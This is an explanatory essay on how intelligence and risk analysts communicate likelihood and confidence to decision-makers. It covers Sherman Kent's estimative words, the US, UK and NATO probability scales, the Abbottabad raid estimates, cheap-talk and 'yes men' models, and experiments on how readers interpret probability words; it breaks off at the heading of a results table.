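# Communicating uncertainty from analysts to decision-makers in intelligence and risk assessment

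## What passes from an analyst to a decision-maker

Governments, armies and companies employ analysts to judge questions that the evidence does not settle, such as whether a neighbouring country is about to attack or how likely a reactor is to fail. These analysts rarely make the decisions that depend on their judgements. They report to a minister, commander or board, and must convey what they think, how confident they are and what their reasons are. Research on how well such reports work draws on psychology, the history of intelligence services and official inquiries into failures.

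In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent illustrated the problem for his colleagues at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) with a briefing. An officer points to a map and makes three statements about a country that Kent calls the Blanks. The first is that there is a new airfield at this spot, with a 10,000-foot runway. The second is that it is almost certainly a military airfield. The third is that the Blanks could easily lengthen the runways and turn the place into a strategic base, and that it is possible they will. If the officer feels bolder, he says they probably will sooner or later.

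Aerial photographs establish the first statement, that there is a new airfield. The second, that it is military, is an inference. The only aircraft on the field are military, many of them stand in protected bays, and the support area looks like those of known military fields. Kent put the likelihood at about 90 percent. The officer has almost no evidence for the third, that the field will become a strategic base, and there may be none to find, since the Blanks may not have decided. A listener who writes down "new military airfield, soon to be a strategic base" records all three statements but not how well each is supported.

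Kent had met the difficulty in March 1951 with NIE 29-51, a National Intelligence Estimate on the danger that the Soviet Union and its satellite states would invade Yugoslavia. These estimates give senior officials the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. Its main judgement was that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he had had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his staff had read the phrase as meaning considerably lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording, the same question. Each had a somewhat different figure in mind, the lowest about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

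The second discovery was worse than the first and shook Kent more. A telephone call can correct a customer's misreading, but nobody had noticed that Board members who approved the same sentence disagreed about the odds of an attack. Some put them at four to one in favor, others at four to one against. NIE 29-51 was the twenty-ninth estimate in its series, and Kent wondered how much of the agreement in the earlier ones had been real.

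He gathered these odds informally and after the event, so the exact figures should be given little weight, but a larger survey supports the general point. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, the article printed after Kent's, Wark asked 240 analysts and 63 policy officers to put percentages on common phrases. He counted a consensus where at least 70 percent of them came within ten points of the most common answer. "Probably" easily met that threshold, with 90 percent of the analysts clustered around 75 and 86 percent of the policy officers around 70. "Serious possibility" did not, with only 49 percent of analysts near their most common answer. Policy officers tended to give lower figures than analysts, as the State Department's planners had, but their most common answer for "serious possibility" was higher, at 70 compared with the analysts' 60.

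Kent's remedy was a probability lexicon, an official list that ties words to ranges of percentages. With a colleague, Max Foster, he began from eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then gave that version up because the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions. The second version had five steps:

- almost certain: 93 percent, give or take about 6
- probable: 75 percent, give or take about 12
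- chances about even: 50 percent, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30 percent, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7 percent, give or take about 5

"Possible" was not one of the steps. Kent wanted to reserve it, without adjectives, for important things whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, resisted. One thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and Kent conceded that many readers were poets too, who would take away only a general impression however carefully the writer chose a word. The CIA did not adopt his list. Official lexicons arrived only in the mid-2000s. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes them as partly a response to the misleading intelligence that preceded the invasion of Iraq.

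### Likelihood, confidence and severity

Kent's list measures only likelihood, which is how probable the analyst judges a statement to be. Analytic confidence is how well founded the analyst takes that judgement to be, and *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) stresses that the two can vary independently. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and found it fair, and someone who has never seen it before, may both put the chance of heads at 50 percent. A run of ten heads should change the second person's estimate a good deal and the first person's hardly at all. Severity, meaning how much harm would follow if the event happened, is separate from both because it depends on the event and not on anyone's evidence.

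This example adds hypothetical details to Kent's account of the officer's third statement. The officer puts the chance of a longer runway within two years at 60 percent, based on the terrain and one report from an untested source. That is a "likely, low confidence" judgement. If the base would bring bombers within range of a capital, the severity is high. A commander might then take the cheap precautions at once and delay the expensive ones until another flight has photographed the site, because the 60 percent rests on so little evidence that the next piece could change it a lot in either direction. If confidence in the same 60 percent were high, the commander would gain less by waiting. A commander who hears only "low confidence" can easily mistake it for "probably not", when the officer thinks the extension is more likely than not.

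Ordinary phrasing blurs likelihood and confidence. Kent noticed this in the phrase "we believe it likely that". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean about 75 percent, a reader who takes both literally should multiply them and get about 56 percent. But the writer meant 75 percent and added "we believe" out of modesty.

### The official lexicons

*Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets out the scale of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the British scale, called the Probability Yardstick. The third scale comes from *AJP-2.1*, NATO's manual of intelligence procedures.

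| United States | United Kingdom (approximate) | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to under 100% | (no term) |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Highly likely, over 90% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% | Likely, 60–90% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to under 50% | Even chance, 40–60% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 10–40% |
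| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Highly unlikely, under 10% |
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0% to 5% | (no term) |
| *Confidence:* never in the same sentence as likelihood; levels not defined | *Confidence:* high, moderate or low, on three criteria | *Confidence:* high, moderate or low, by quality of evidence |

An analyst who thinks something is 85 percent likely would write "very likely" in Washington, "highly likely" in London and "likely" at a NATO headquarters. "Highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent to a British reader but more than 90 percent to a NATO one. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) warns that such mismatches may make matters worse when organisations work together, and cites earlier research in which attaching numerical ranges to the words largely failed to standardise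 how people understood them.

The bands also have problems at their edges. Adjacent American bands share end points, so 80 percent is both "likely" and "very likely". The British bands have gaps between them, and no British term fits an exactly even chance. Dhami made both complaints in 2018, about the American list and an older British one. The officer's 60 percent falls within "likely" on the American and British scales, but on NATO's it is the boundary between "even chance" and "likely".

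The UK government argues against giving a single figure, such as 55 percent, because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data and the figure would look more precise than it is. This is a fair concern, but a band can group together very different probabilities. NATO's "likely" covers both a 60 percent and a 90 percent chance, and few people would prepare for the two in the same way. Wide bands also make it harder to check an analyst's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.

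The three bodies differ more on confidence than on likelihood. ODNI asks analysts to explain what their confidence rests on, such as the quantity and quality of their sources and their grasp of the topic. Its rule against putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence guards against the confusion Kent found in "we believe it likely". ODNI does not define "high", "moderate" and "low". NATO defines them by the evidence: high confidence needs good information from several kinds of collection, while low confidence goes with fragmentary information or doubtful sources. British analysts consider their information and the rigour of their analysis, but also how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. So with excellent sources on a fast-moving crisis, a NATO analyst could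 well report "high" confidence and a British analyst "moderate".

The American scale has not changed since January 2015. Later amendments to the directive concern annual training and the ombuds, an official who hears complaints of biased analysis. The British text dates from 24 March 2025, and as of June 2026 the UK government listed no update to it. The NATO bands above come from the draft that went out for ratification, and commercial catalogues differ on whether the manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016), is still in force.

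### From evidence to decision

The Yugoslav estimate went through most of the stages that an important judgement goes through today. It began with evidence of military and propaganda preparations in the satellite states. The agencies sent written contributions to the Office of National Estimates, which drafted the full assessment. About twenty specialists worked on the draft. The Board then oversaw a nearly final text, which an interagency committee under the Director of Central Intelligence revised and approved. The judgement that mattered was in the last paragraph of the conclusions. Later estimates put such judgements at the front as key judgements, a short summary that is often the only part a leader reads.

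After the written text comes the briefing, where someone presents the judgement in person, answers questions and chooses what to stress. In Kent's account, the closest thing to a briefing is his informal talk with the chairman of the Policy Planning Staff, where odds came up only because the chairman asked. The last stage is the decision, but Kent does not say what the planners did once they knew he had meant 65 percent.

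Somebody can alter the judgement at every stage, and changes made by senior people are harder to challenge. Kent pointed out that if a Director chairing the final review introduced new wording, nobody in the room was likely to tell him that the lexicon ruled it out. The officials who receive estimates also apply pressure. When estimators said that something was impossible to estimate, officials asked what they were paid for, or said it would be a pity to have to consult people who knew far less. The estimators generally gave in and supplied an estimate, with grave reservations.

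Whether such reservations survive depends first on how the assessment is summarized. A caveat, a statement of what is unknown, assumed or disputed in an assessment, is easy to cut because the conclusion reads well without it. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how the Blanks might divide a hypothetical stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. Fearing that the tables would be separated from the warnings, the office overprinted the tables in red with an instruction not to use them without the cautionary text. An unintended effect of the American rule on separate sentences is that an aide can copy the sentence on likelihood and leave out the one on confidence.

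Even when no information is lost, framing, the choice among accurate ways of saying the same thing, can push a reader towards different conclusions. Kent told his readers that writing that Fidel Castro is unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane is the same as saying there is around a 25 percent chance that he will try. He also worried that calling a 30 percent chance "improbable" would sound much more negative than the writer intended. A lexicon is little help with this, since both versions of the Castro sentence comply with it.

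The judgement may also pass through someone whose job is to argue for one side. ODNI forbids analysts to shape an assessment to advocate a policy, but its directive binds intelligence agencies, not the officials who take their papers into a budget meeting. In such a meeting, one official could have taken "serious possibility" to mean 80 percent and an opponent could have taken it to mean 20 percent, and neither would have misquoted the estimate. Some organisations create such a role on purpose. NATO lists devil's advocacy among its review techniques, in which analysts use the information behind an assessment to try to disprove its conclusion.

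Commitment is a decision-maker's prior stake in a course of action, whether public, personal, political or financial. A committed leader may receive a judgement with its odds and caveats intact and still give it little weight. A minister who has promised parliament that there will be no war has something to lose by accepting a 65 percent chance of war, and can cite the analysts' "low confidence" as a respectable reason to set the figure aside. A minister who has already ordered mobilisation can treat the same caveat as a minor detail.

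Companies that develop advanced AI have a similar chain. Testers measure what a new model can do, other staff turn the results into an overall judgement of risk, and executives and boards decide how to respond. Summary, framing, advocacy and commitment can alter a judgement there too.

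## Theory: what a report should tell a leader, and how doubt drops out of it

In the spring of 2011, the American government had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be living. Intelligence officers had reportedly found the compound by following a man who, they suspected, had once worked as bin Laden's courier. In a telephone call, the man had said he was "with the same people as before". If he meant al-Qaeda, bin Laden could well be inside. But much of the evidence would also have fitted another wanted terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

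That March President Barack Obama asked his advisers to lay out the uncertainty as clearly as they could. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, repeat the estimates that journalist Mark Bowden later collected. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95 percent. Michael Morell, one of the agency's most senior officials, said 60. Most people were at about 80, and a few were at 40 or even 30. The lowest estimate came from a Red Team told to question the evidence. Obama said the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and called it a flip of the coin. Some weeks later he ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there.

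The outcome does not show which adviser judged best, because events with likelihoods of 60 percent and 95 percent both happen more often than not. It also does not prove that the discussion went well. Friedman and Zeckhauser ask what the advisers should have told the president, and they answer from decision theory, which works out how people should choose under uncertainty to fit their own beliefs and aims. They argue that a leader choosing between actions today needs a single number for likelihood, and that a leader deciding whether to choose today or next month also needs to know how far new evidence could move that number.

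### One number for acting

Their case for the single number can be set out in five steps.

1. Bets reveal how likely a person thinks something is. Offer someone a prize either if a foreign leader falls this year or if a marble drawn from an urn of 30 red and 70 black ones is red. Whoever prefers to bet on the leader's fall thinks it at least 30 percent likely. Changing the mix of marbles until the person no longer minds which bet to take gives the exact figure.
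2. Now suppose an analyst has two estimates of the chance that bin Laden is in the compound, 40 percent and 80 percent, and finds them equally plausible. The analyst is in the position of someone who must draw from one of two urns, with 40 red marbles in one and 80 in the other, and cannot tell which is which.
3. The chance of drawing red is half of 40 percent plus half of 80 percent, which is 60 percent.
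4. Anyone who acts as if the chance were lower gives the 40 percent estimate extra weight, and anyone who acts as if it were higher gives extra weight to the 80. Both contradict the second step.
5. So a range of 40 to 80 percent, with no reason to favour any part of it, calls for the same action as a flat 60.

Estimates that are not equally plausible can still be averaged, with more weight given to the more plausible ones. If the higher estimate deserves twice the weight of the lower one, the average is 67 percent. A plain average of four figures from the Abbottabad meeting, 40, 60, 80 and 95, is 69. The Red Team had orders to be sceptical, so its figure of 40 should count for less, and leaving it out raises the average to 78. The team leader may have grown too attached to evidence his own people gathered. Without his 95 as well, the average is 70.

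In the meeting, Obama had to do this weighing, and he knew less than his advisers did about the evidence and about some of the advisers. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have the analysts do it, perhaps through a "synthesizer" who judges the competing estimates without analyzing the underlying question.

The same reasoning counts against the probability lexicons. A reader who takes "remote" to mean anything from zero to 10 percent, with no reason to favor any part of that range, should treat it as 5 percent. Five percent is probably a gross exaggeration of the chance that terrorists will soon capture a Pakistani nuclear weapon. "Remote" covers both one chance in ten and one in a million, and the difference matters a great deal when the potential harm is so large. The present American scale has no term for likelihoods below 1 percent.

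### How far the number could move

Agencies usually use analytic confidence to describe the evidence an analyst has now. Friedman and Zeckhauser think a leader has more use for an estimate's "responsiveness," which is how much it might shift within a stated time as new evidence arrives.

Suppose a commander gains 1 by acting on a true report, loses 1 by acting on a false one, and gets 0 by doing nothing. The commander should then act whenever a report is more than 50 percent likely to be true. Two reports arrive, each 60 percent likely to be true, so acting on either one today is worth 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2.

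For the first report, another week of work will change the 60 to either 30 or 90, with equal chance. At 90 the commander acts, which is worth 0.8, and at 30 the commander holds back, which is worth 0. The average is 0.4, twice the value of acting at once, so the week is worth taking unless the delay loses more than 0.2. For the second report, the same week will change the 60 to 58 or 62. The commander will act in either case and the average stays at 0.2, so waiting is a mistake if the delay reduces the value at all.

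The label "low confidence" could fit both reports, but thin evidence is a reason to wait only if better evidence is coming. By April 2011, few analysts would have claimed high confidence about Abbottabad. They may also have used up nearly every way to learn more, and each passing week raised the risk that bin Laden would notice he was being watched.

Engineers reason the same way when deciding whether to measure something more precisely before they build. The value of information is the expected benefit of learning more before making a choice, and it is zero when nothing they could learn would change that choice. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) also proposes telling decision-makers the probability that new information would change their decision. For the commander, that probability is 50 percent with the first report and zero with the second,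 a difference that is easy to explain in a briefing.

Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote three hypothetical statements that analysts could have given Obama, each starting from a 70 percent likelihood that bin Laden is present. In the first, no new information is coming, and further study is equally likely to leave the estimate at 60, 70 or 80 percent. In the second, there is a 5 percent chance of learning that he is absent, a 75 percent chance that the estimate rises to 80 percent and a 20 percent chance that it falls to 50 percent. In the third, there is a 15 percent chance of establishing that he is absent and a 35 percent chance of establishing that he is present; otherwise the estimate stays the same.

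They did not put a value on waiting, because that depends on the president's preferences, but we can calculate it for two hypothetical presidents. One acts when the probability is above 50 percent, like the commander. The other thinks a failed raid is three times as bad as a successful one is good, so acts only above 75 percent. The table gives the value of waiting a month, before subtracting any loss from the delay, with a successful raid worth 1.

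| What a month may bring | Acts above 50% | Acts above 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 70 or 80 percent | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0, 50 or 80 percent | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Certainty either way, or no change | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Waiting a month for small shifts in the estimate would not help the bolder president, who would order the raid at 60, 70 or 80 percent. The more cautious president would not order it today but might if the estimate rose to 80 percent. An analyst who does not know the leader's threshold therefore cannot judge whether waiting is worthwhile, but can report how the estimate might change and how likely each change is.

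Statements of this kind also expose a common inconsistency, where analysts expect next month's evidence to raise their estimate but don't raise it now. The average of the possible future estimates must equal the present one, and in all three statements it is 70. This rule covers only evidence about whether Bin Laden is in the compound now. He might also flee in the meantime, and the leader needs a separate warning about that.

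### Objections to the single number

*The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's site, says that Friedman and Zeckhauser misread Obama. On this account, when he spoke of a coin he was recognising that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not putting the likelihood at 0.5. His later remark that he had been given "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" gives this reading some support. Yet he also told the room that he could not assume any "greater certainty than that", which does sound like a statement of degree. If Kay's reading is right, Friedman and Zeckhauser lose one piece of evidence, because they treat the fifty-fifty as a sign that Obama gave the low estimates too much influence. Their argument about what he should have been told is unaffected, because a president who admits to not knowing still has to decide whether to send the helicopters,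 and sending them would have been much harder to defend at 5 percent than at 70.

Most people, however, do not treat a vague 60 percent like a firm one. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described one urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles and another with an unknown mix of the two. People will pay to draw from the known urn when red wins the prize, and pay again to draw from it when black wins. If these choices reflected their estimates of likelihood, red and black would each be less than 50 percent likely in the unknown urn, which is impossible. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this preference, known as ambiguity aversion, a fallacy that training could reduce. They add that caution belongs in how the leader values outcomes. An analyst who adjusted estimates for safety would have to lower the estimated chance of finding bin Laden and raise that of a terrorist attack, and would then be making part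 of the leader's decision without saying so.

A more technical objection is that evidence doesn't always support a single probability. On this view, the commander may be entitled to believe only that the likelihood lies between 40 and 80 percent, with no opinion about how plausible each part of the range is. With the earlier payoffs, acting is worth minus 0.2 at 40 percent and 0.6 at 80 percent. One established rule is to choose the action whose worst expected result is best. A commander who follows this rule stays put when given the range but acts when told "60 percent." So the claim that a range and its midpoint are logically equivalent depends on the second step of the argument, where the analyst finds the two estimates equally plausible. Someone who rejects that step can also avoid the contradiction in Ellsberg's example.

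The drawback is that a set of probabilities no longer determines what to do. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) shows that such a set gives neither a single ranking of the actions nor a single value for learning more. In the commander's case, knowing the truth would be worth 0.4 if the likelihood is 40 percent, 0.5 if it is 50 percent and 0.2 if it is 80 percent. The commander must add a rule for choosing, and different rules give different answers. Iskandar cites earlier work showing that people who don't average over outcomes in the usual way may even prefer not to receive information.

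The worst-case rule also looks odd when applied to Abbottabad, because the decision would have rested on the lowest estimate in the room, which came from the people who had been ordered to be sceptical. Iskandar accepts that the rule can be conservative when the set is broad or includes extreme members. A range is still useful if the report also gives a best single figure and the reasons for the range, since a leader can then follow either school. A leader given only the range has to weigh the possibilities without help.

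Averaging has another weakness, which its proponents acknowledge. It assumes that all the analysts have seen the same evidence. In their example, two analysts initially think a state is 5 percent likely to attack its neighbour this year. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent, but an analyst who knew both facts should be well above 40. If the imports and the exercises are independent signs of an attack, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 84 percent.

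In the Abbottabad case, by contrast, Morell said that the advisers were all looking at the same material and differed because of their past experience. His own caution came from having worked on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons. Averaging estimates is reasonable when advisers differ for such reasons. But ten advisers who all say 80 percent because of one phone call have contributed only one piece of evidence, and if they misunderstood what the courier meant, all ten estimates are too high.

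Another worry, which the UK government shares, is that a bare number looks more scientific than it is. Some experts withhold their uncertainty for this reason. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that decision-makers must then guess how strong the evidence is, and may guess wrong. Giving a figure and stating explicitly what could change it at least reduces the guessing.

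### How organisations absorb uncertainty

No president can read the raw material behind forty intelligence reviews, so other people read it and pass on their conclusions. James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958), a founding text on how firms and agencies make decisions. It occurs when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference to the next office without the evidence or any doubts about it.

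Doubt can drop out of a report without anyone lying, and an organisation that tried to prevent this entirely would produce more paper than it could read. But the next reader can no longer examine the inference, only decide whether to trust whoever made it. This gives considerable influence to the people nearest the evidence, however junior they are.

The single number that Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend also absorbs uncertainty. Suppose the synthesizer's 60 percent combines two estimates, 80 percent if the courier has gone back to al-Qaeda and 40 percent if he has not. A leader who hears only the 60 percent has enough to decide on a raid today, but will not know to ask about the courier, which is the question further collection should concentrate on. Their proposal partly addresses this, because analysts who state responsiveness must also explain why the estimate might change.

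Absorption does most damage when it happens several times in a row. Imagine that the case for bin Laden's presence had rested on three inferences, each made by a different office:

- The courier is working for al-Qaeda again: 80 percent.
- If so, the compound shelters one of its senior leaders: 80 percent.
- If it does, that leader is bin Laden: 80 percent.

The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. On the American scale, each office can properly write "likely". If the second office treats the first one's "likely" as settled, and the third does the same with the second's, the final paper will read "bin Laden is likely to be in the compound". Each author has described their own step accurately, but a 51 percent chance now looks to the reader like 80 percent. Official inquiries found this fault, known as layering, in the American assessments of Iraq's weapons in 2002.

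The American term "likely" covers 55 to 80 percent, so a chain of three "likely" steps has a 17 to 51 percent chance of holding, which is too low for the chain itself to be called "likely".

The figures can be multiplied only if each states how likely a step is given that the earlier ones are true, as in the list above. If the offices had instead given three separate likelihoods of 80 percent for overlapping claims, the chance that all were true could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. A conclusion can also be right for some reason outside the chain. Bin Laden might have been in the house even if the analysts had misunderstood the courier, and if the chance of that were 10 percent, the overall likelihood would rise from 51 to 56 percent. Readers can make these corrections if the report names its steps, but not if it gives only the last "likely."

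Doubt can drop out even earlier, when managers judge analysts by how often they are right. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, criticise the popular idea that analysts should try to improve their "batting average". They imagine an analyst in the spring of 2012 who thinks it 60 percent likely that President Bashar al-Assad of Syria will survive the year. If she predicts that he will, her expected score is 0.6. If she instead reports the probabilities of both outcomes and earns 0.6 points if he stays and 0.4 if he goes, her expected score falls to 0.52. This scoring rewards her for hiding the 40 percent and for ignoring unlikely events with serious consequences. A manager can easily fix the scoring by penalising her by the square of the distance between her stated probability and what happens. Her expected penalty is then 0.24 for saying 60 percent and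 0.40 for claiming certainty.

### An analyst with a stake in the decision

The discussion so far assumes that analysts don't want to influence the leader's decision. If they do, averaging their estimates gives them a reason to exaggerate. In a group of four, an adviser who favours the raid and says 95 percent instead of 80 raises the average by nearly four points. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge the problem and rely on professional pride to limit it, and on colleagues to notice exaggeration and discount it. But an adviser who expects to be discounted has a reason to exaggerate more.

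In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled communication between an informed adviser and a decision-maker who want different outcomes. In the simplest version of their model, the level of a threat is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The analyst sees the exact level, but the leader does not see it at all. The leader chooses how much to prepare and wants preparation to equal the threat, losing the square of any gap. The analyst wants preparation to exceed the threat by a fixed amount, the bias, and loses the square of the distance from that higher target. The analyst's message affects these losses only through the leader's choice. The leader cannot check the message, and both know the bias.

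Suppose the analyst has a bias of 0.05, meaning that he wants the leader to prepare as if the threat were 0.05 higher than it is. If the leader believed every report, an analyst who saw a threat of 0.50 would report 0.55. A leader who knew this would subtract 0.05, the analyst would then add 0.10, and so on without end, so the leader can't rely on exact figures. Broad categories can still be reliable, because exaggerating by a whole category would lead to more preparation than even the analyst wants.

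The model fixes how broad these categories must be. On hearing a message, the leader prepares for the middle of the range it covers. At the boundary between two categories the analyst must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise analysts just below the boundary would send the higher one. That is possible only if the analyst's preferred level there, the boundary plus the bias, lies exactly halfway between the two middles. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, derives the consequence: each category must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If *b* is the bias and *N* the number of categories, they fit between 0 and 1 only when

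2*b* × *N* × (*N* − 1) < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, three categories fit (0.6) but four do not (1.2). With a bias of 0.1, two categories fit (0.4) but three do not (1.2). The table shows the most informative outcome in each case. The typical error is the square root of the leader's average squared error.

| Bias | What each message can mean | The leader prepares for | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
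| 0.05 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 | 0.07; 0.30; 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0 to 0.30; 0.30 to 1 | 0.15; 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.29 |

An analyst who wants only 5 points more preparation than the leader does can therefore send at most three distinguishable messages, however many words the official lexicon provides. The most alarming message is the vaguest, covering more than half the scale, because an analyst with this bias is tempted to report high. The leader's estimates are right on average, but their typical error is 13 points, much larger than the bias that caused it. The analyst also does worse than if they could be bound to tell the exact truth, which would bring the result nearer to their own target. This is the best case, as the model always allows another outcome in which the leader ignores every message and the analyst, knowing this, sends nothing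 of value.

The mathematics is sound, although the original proof that such categories exist contained incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) identified them and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem. A government department or a company may not closely resemble the model, because several of the model's assumptions often fail.

In the model, the analyst sends only words, which the leader cannot check. In practice, an intelligence officer can show a photograph, and a leader can draw conclusions when nobody offers one. Sourcing rules, such as ODNI's requirement that analysts explain the basis of their confidence, also let a reader check part of the message. The model further assumes that the analyst chooses the wording after seeing the threat. An agency can convey more if it sets rules in advance for reporting each kind of finding and keeps to them, provided the leader believes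 that it does.

Crawford and Sobel also allow only one message, while a briefing is a conversation. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, found that a long exchange improves on a single message for biases between about 0.13 and 0.35. That range includes biases of 0.25 and above, at which a single message conveys nothing. At lower biases, two rounds of talk are enough to reach the best result.

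Leaders can also consult several people. Wolitzky describes a case in which two senders both know the truth and the leader threatens to do something both would hate if their reports differ. Neither sender then gains by lying if the other is honest. At Abbottabad, this threat would have been disastrous, because the advisers disagreed in good faith about ambiguous evidence, and punishing disagreement would have taught them to agree on a figure before the meeting. Models of advocates paid to argue opposite sides make different assumptions about what each advocate can find and show.

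The assumption that the leader knows the bias is perhaps the least realistic. A president may not know that an adviser has a stake in the raid, let alone that it is worth 5 points rather than 10. A leader who underestimates the bias will take exaggeration at face value, and one who overestimates it will dismiss a sound warning. The limits of three messages and two therefore belong to a very simplified case and shouldn't be expected in a real ministry. But readers who suspect a motive will probably still discount fine distinctions, even when the analyst drew them honestly.

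### Yes men

An analyst who does not care about the decision may still care what the boss thinks of the report. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) considers a firm that wants its employees to work hard at finding something out, but whose supervisors can judge that work only subjectively. Employees then have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the paper's mechanism. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and asks an employee for a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can reward effort only by rewarding answers close to the boss's own. This works as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks, because working hard on the question is then the best way to come close. Once the employee can get a hint of the boss's view, studying the boss also helps the employee come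 close.

For example, an analyst's evidence points to a 60 percent chance of war, but the analyst hears that the minister thinks it is about 20 percent. The analyst will look more competent to the minister by reporting 35 percent than by reporting 60. The minister will take the 35 for an independent judgement and conclude that someone with better information broadly agrees, when the figure is mostly the minister's own guess, adjusted slightly for the evidence. A lexicon does not prevent this, since "unlikely" is the correct American term for 35 percent.

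The rewards that a firm uses to make people work also give them an incentive to conform. Prendergast therefore concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. He also expects conformity to lead to more centralised decisions, because superiors gain less from asking subordinates who repeat what their superiors already believe.

The model fits much better when a question takes decades to settle, or when a successful policy makes it impossible to settle, because the boss's opinion may then be the only standard for judging advisers. It fits the Abbottabad meeting less well, because everyone knew within weeks whether bin Laden had been there, and an agency could in principle have rewarded the advisers for accuracy.

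In the model, a sensible boss hides their own view until the report is in, but Overcoming Bias observes that real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions plain from the start. The post proposes that these bosses want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Both explanations are speculative, but they suggest that some bosses want agreement more than information, a motive that Prendergast left out.

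Leaders may not discount a subordinate's agreement either. A boss who understood the incentives would learn little from it and gain no confidence. But *Set Up for a Fall*, a study of chief executives by Park, Westphal and Stern, argues that frequent flattery and agreement from managers and board members can make a chief executive overconfident in their strategic judgement.

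## Experiments on probability words, numbers and confidence levels

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30 percent chance of success. They wrote to President John F. Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean favourable odds (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). David Gray, the brigadier general who wrote the report, said afterwards that he and his colleagues had expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good".

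To measure how often readers misinterpret statements of probability, researchers give many people the same sentence and ask what probability they think the writer had in mind.

### Whether readers recover the intended likelihood

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. They first saw NATO's probability scale, some without its percentages, and then read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. One group read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of the civilians would survive, or would die. A second group read the same word with NATO's range beside it, and a third read only the range, such as a 60 to 90 percent chance. Everyone then gave a best, lowest and highest estimate of the probability the analyst meant.

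Among people who had seen the full scale but whose forecast contained only the word, 40 percent gave a best estimate inside NATO's range. When the forecast included the range, with or without the word, 69 percent did. Among people given only words, the median estimate was about 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely", so the forecast gave the median reader almost no information. More than a third of this group answered within one percentage point of 50, compared with 9 percent of those given both the word and the range and 6 percent of those given only the range.

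Many of these people probably meant "I don't know". The scenario may also have misled them, because the only proportion in the verbal version was "half of these civilians". When Mandel and Irwin left these people out, the medians moved into the right ranges, but readers of words still agreed with the scale less than readers of numbers did. Even so, nearly a third of the people who read a numerical range gave a best estimate outside it, with the sentence still on the screen.

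Agencies usually print the scale on a separate page. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) examined how much this helps. They showed eight sentences from American intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. One group got no scale. Depending on their group, the others could open the American scale through a link, see a probability word's range by moving the mouse over it, or read the range in brackets in the sentence. Fewer than half of those with the link opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences.

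David Budescu and colleagues had published a similar test in 2012 with sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has its own scale. The table shows how often readers' best estimates fell inside the official range in the three experiments.

| Study and scale | Word only | Word, scale available separately | Word with range in the sentence | Range only |
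|---|---|---|---|---|
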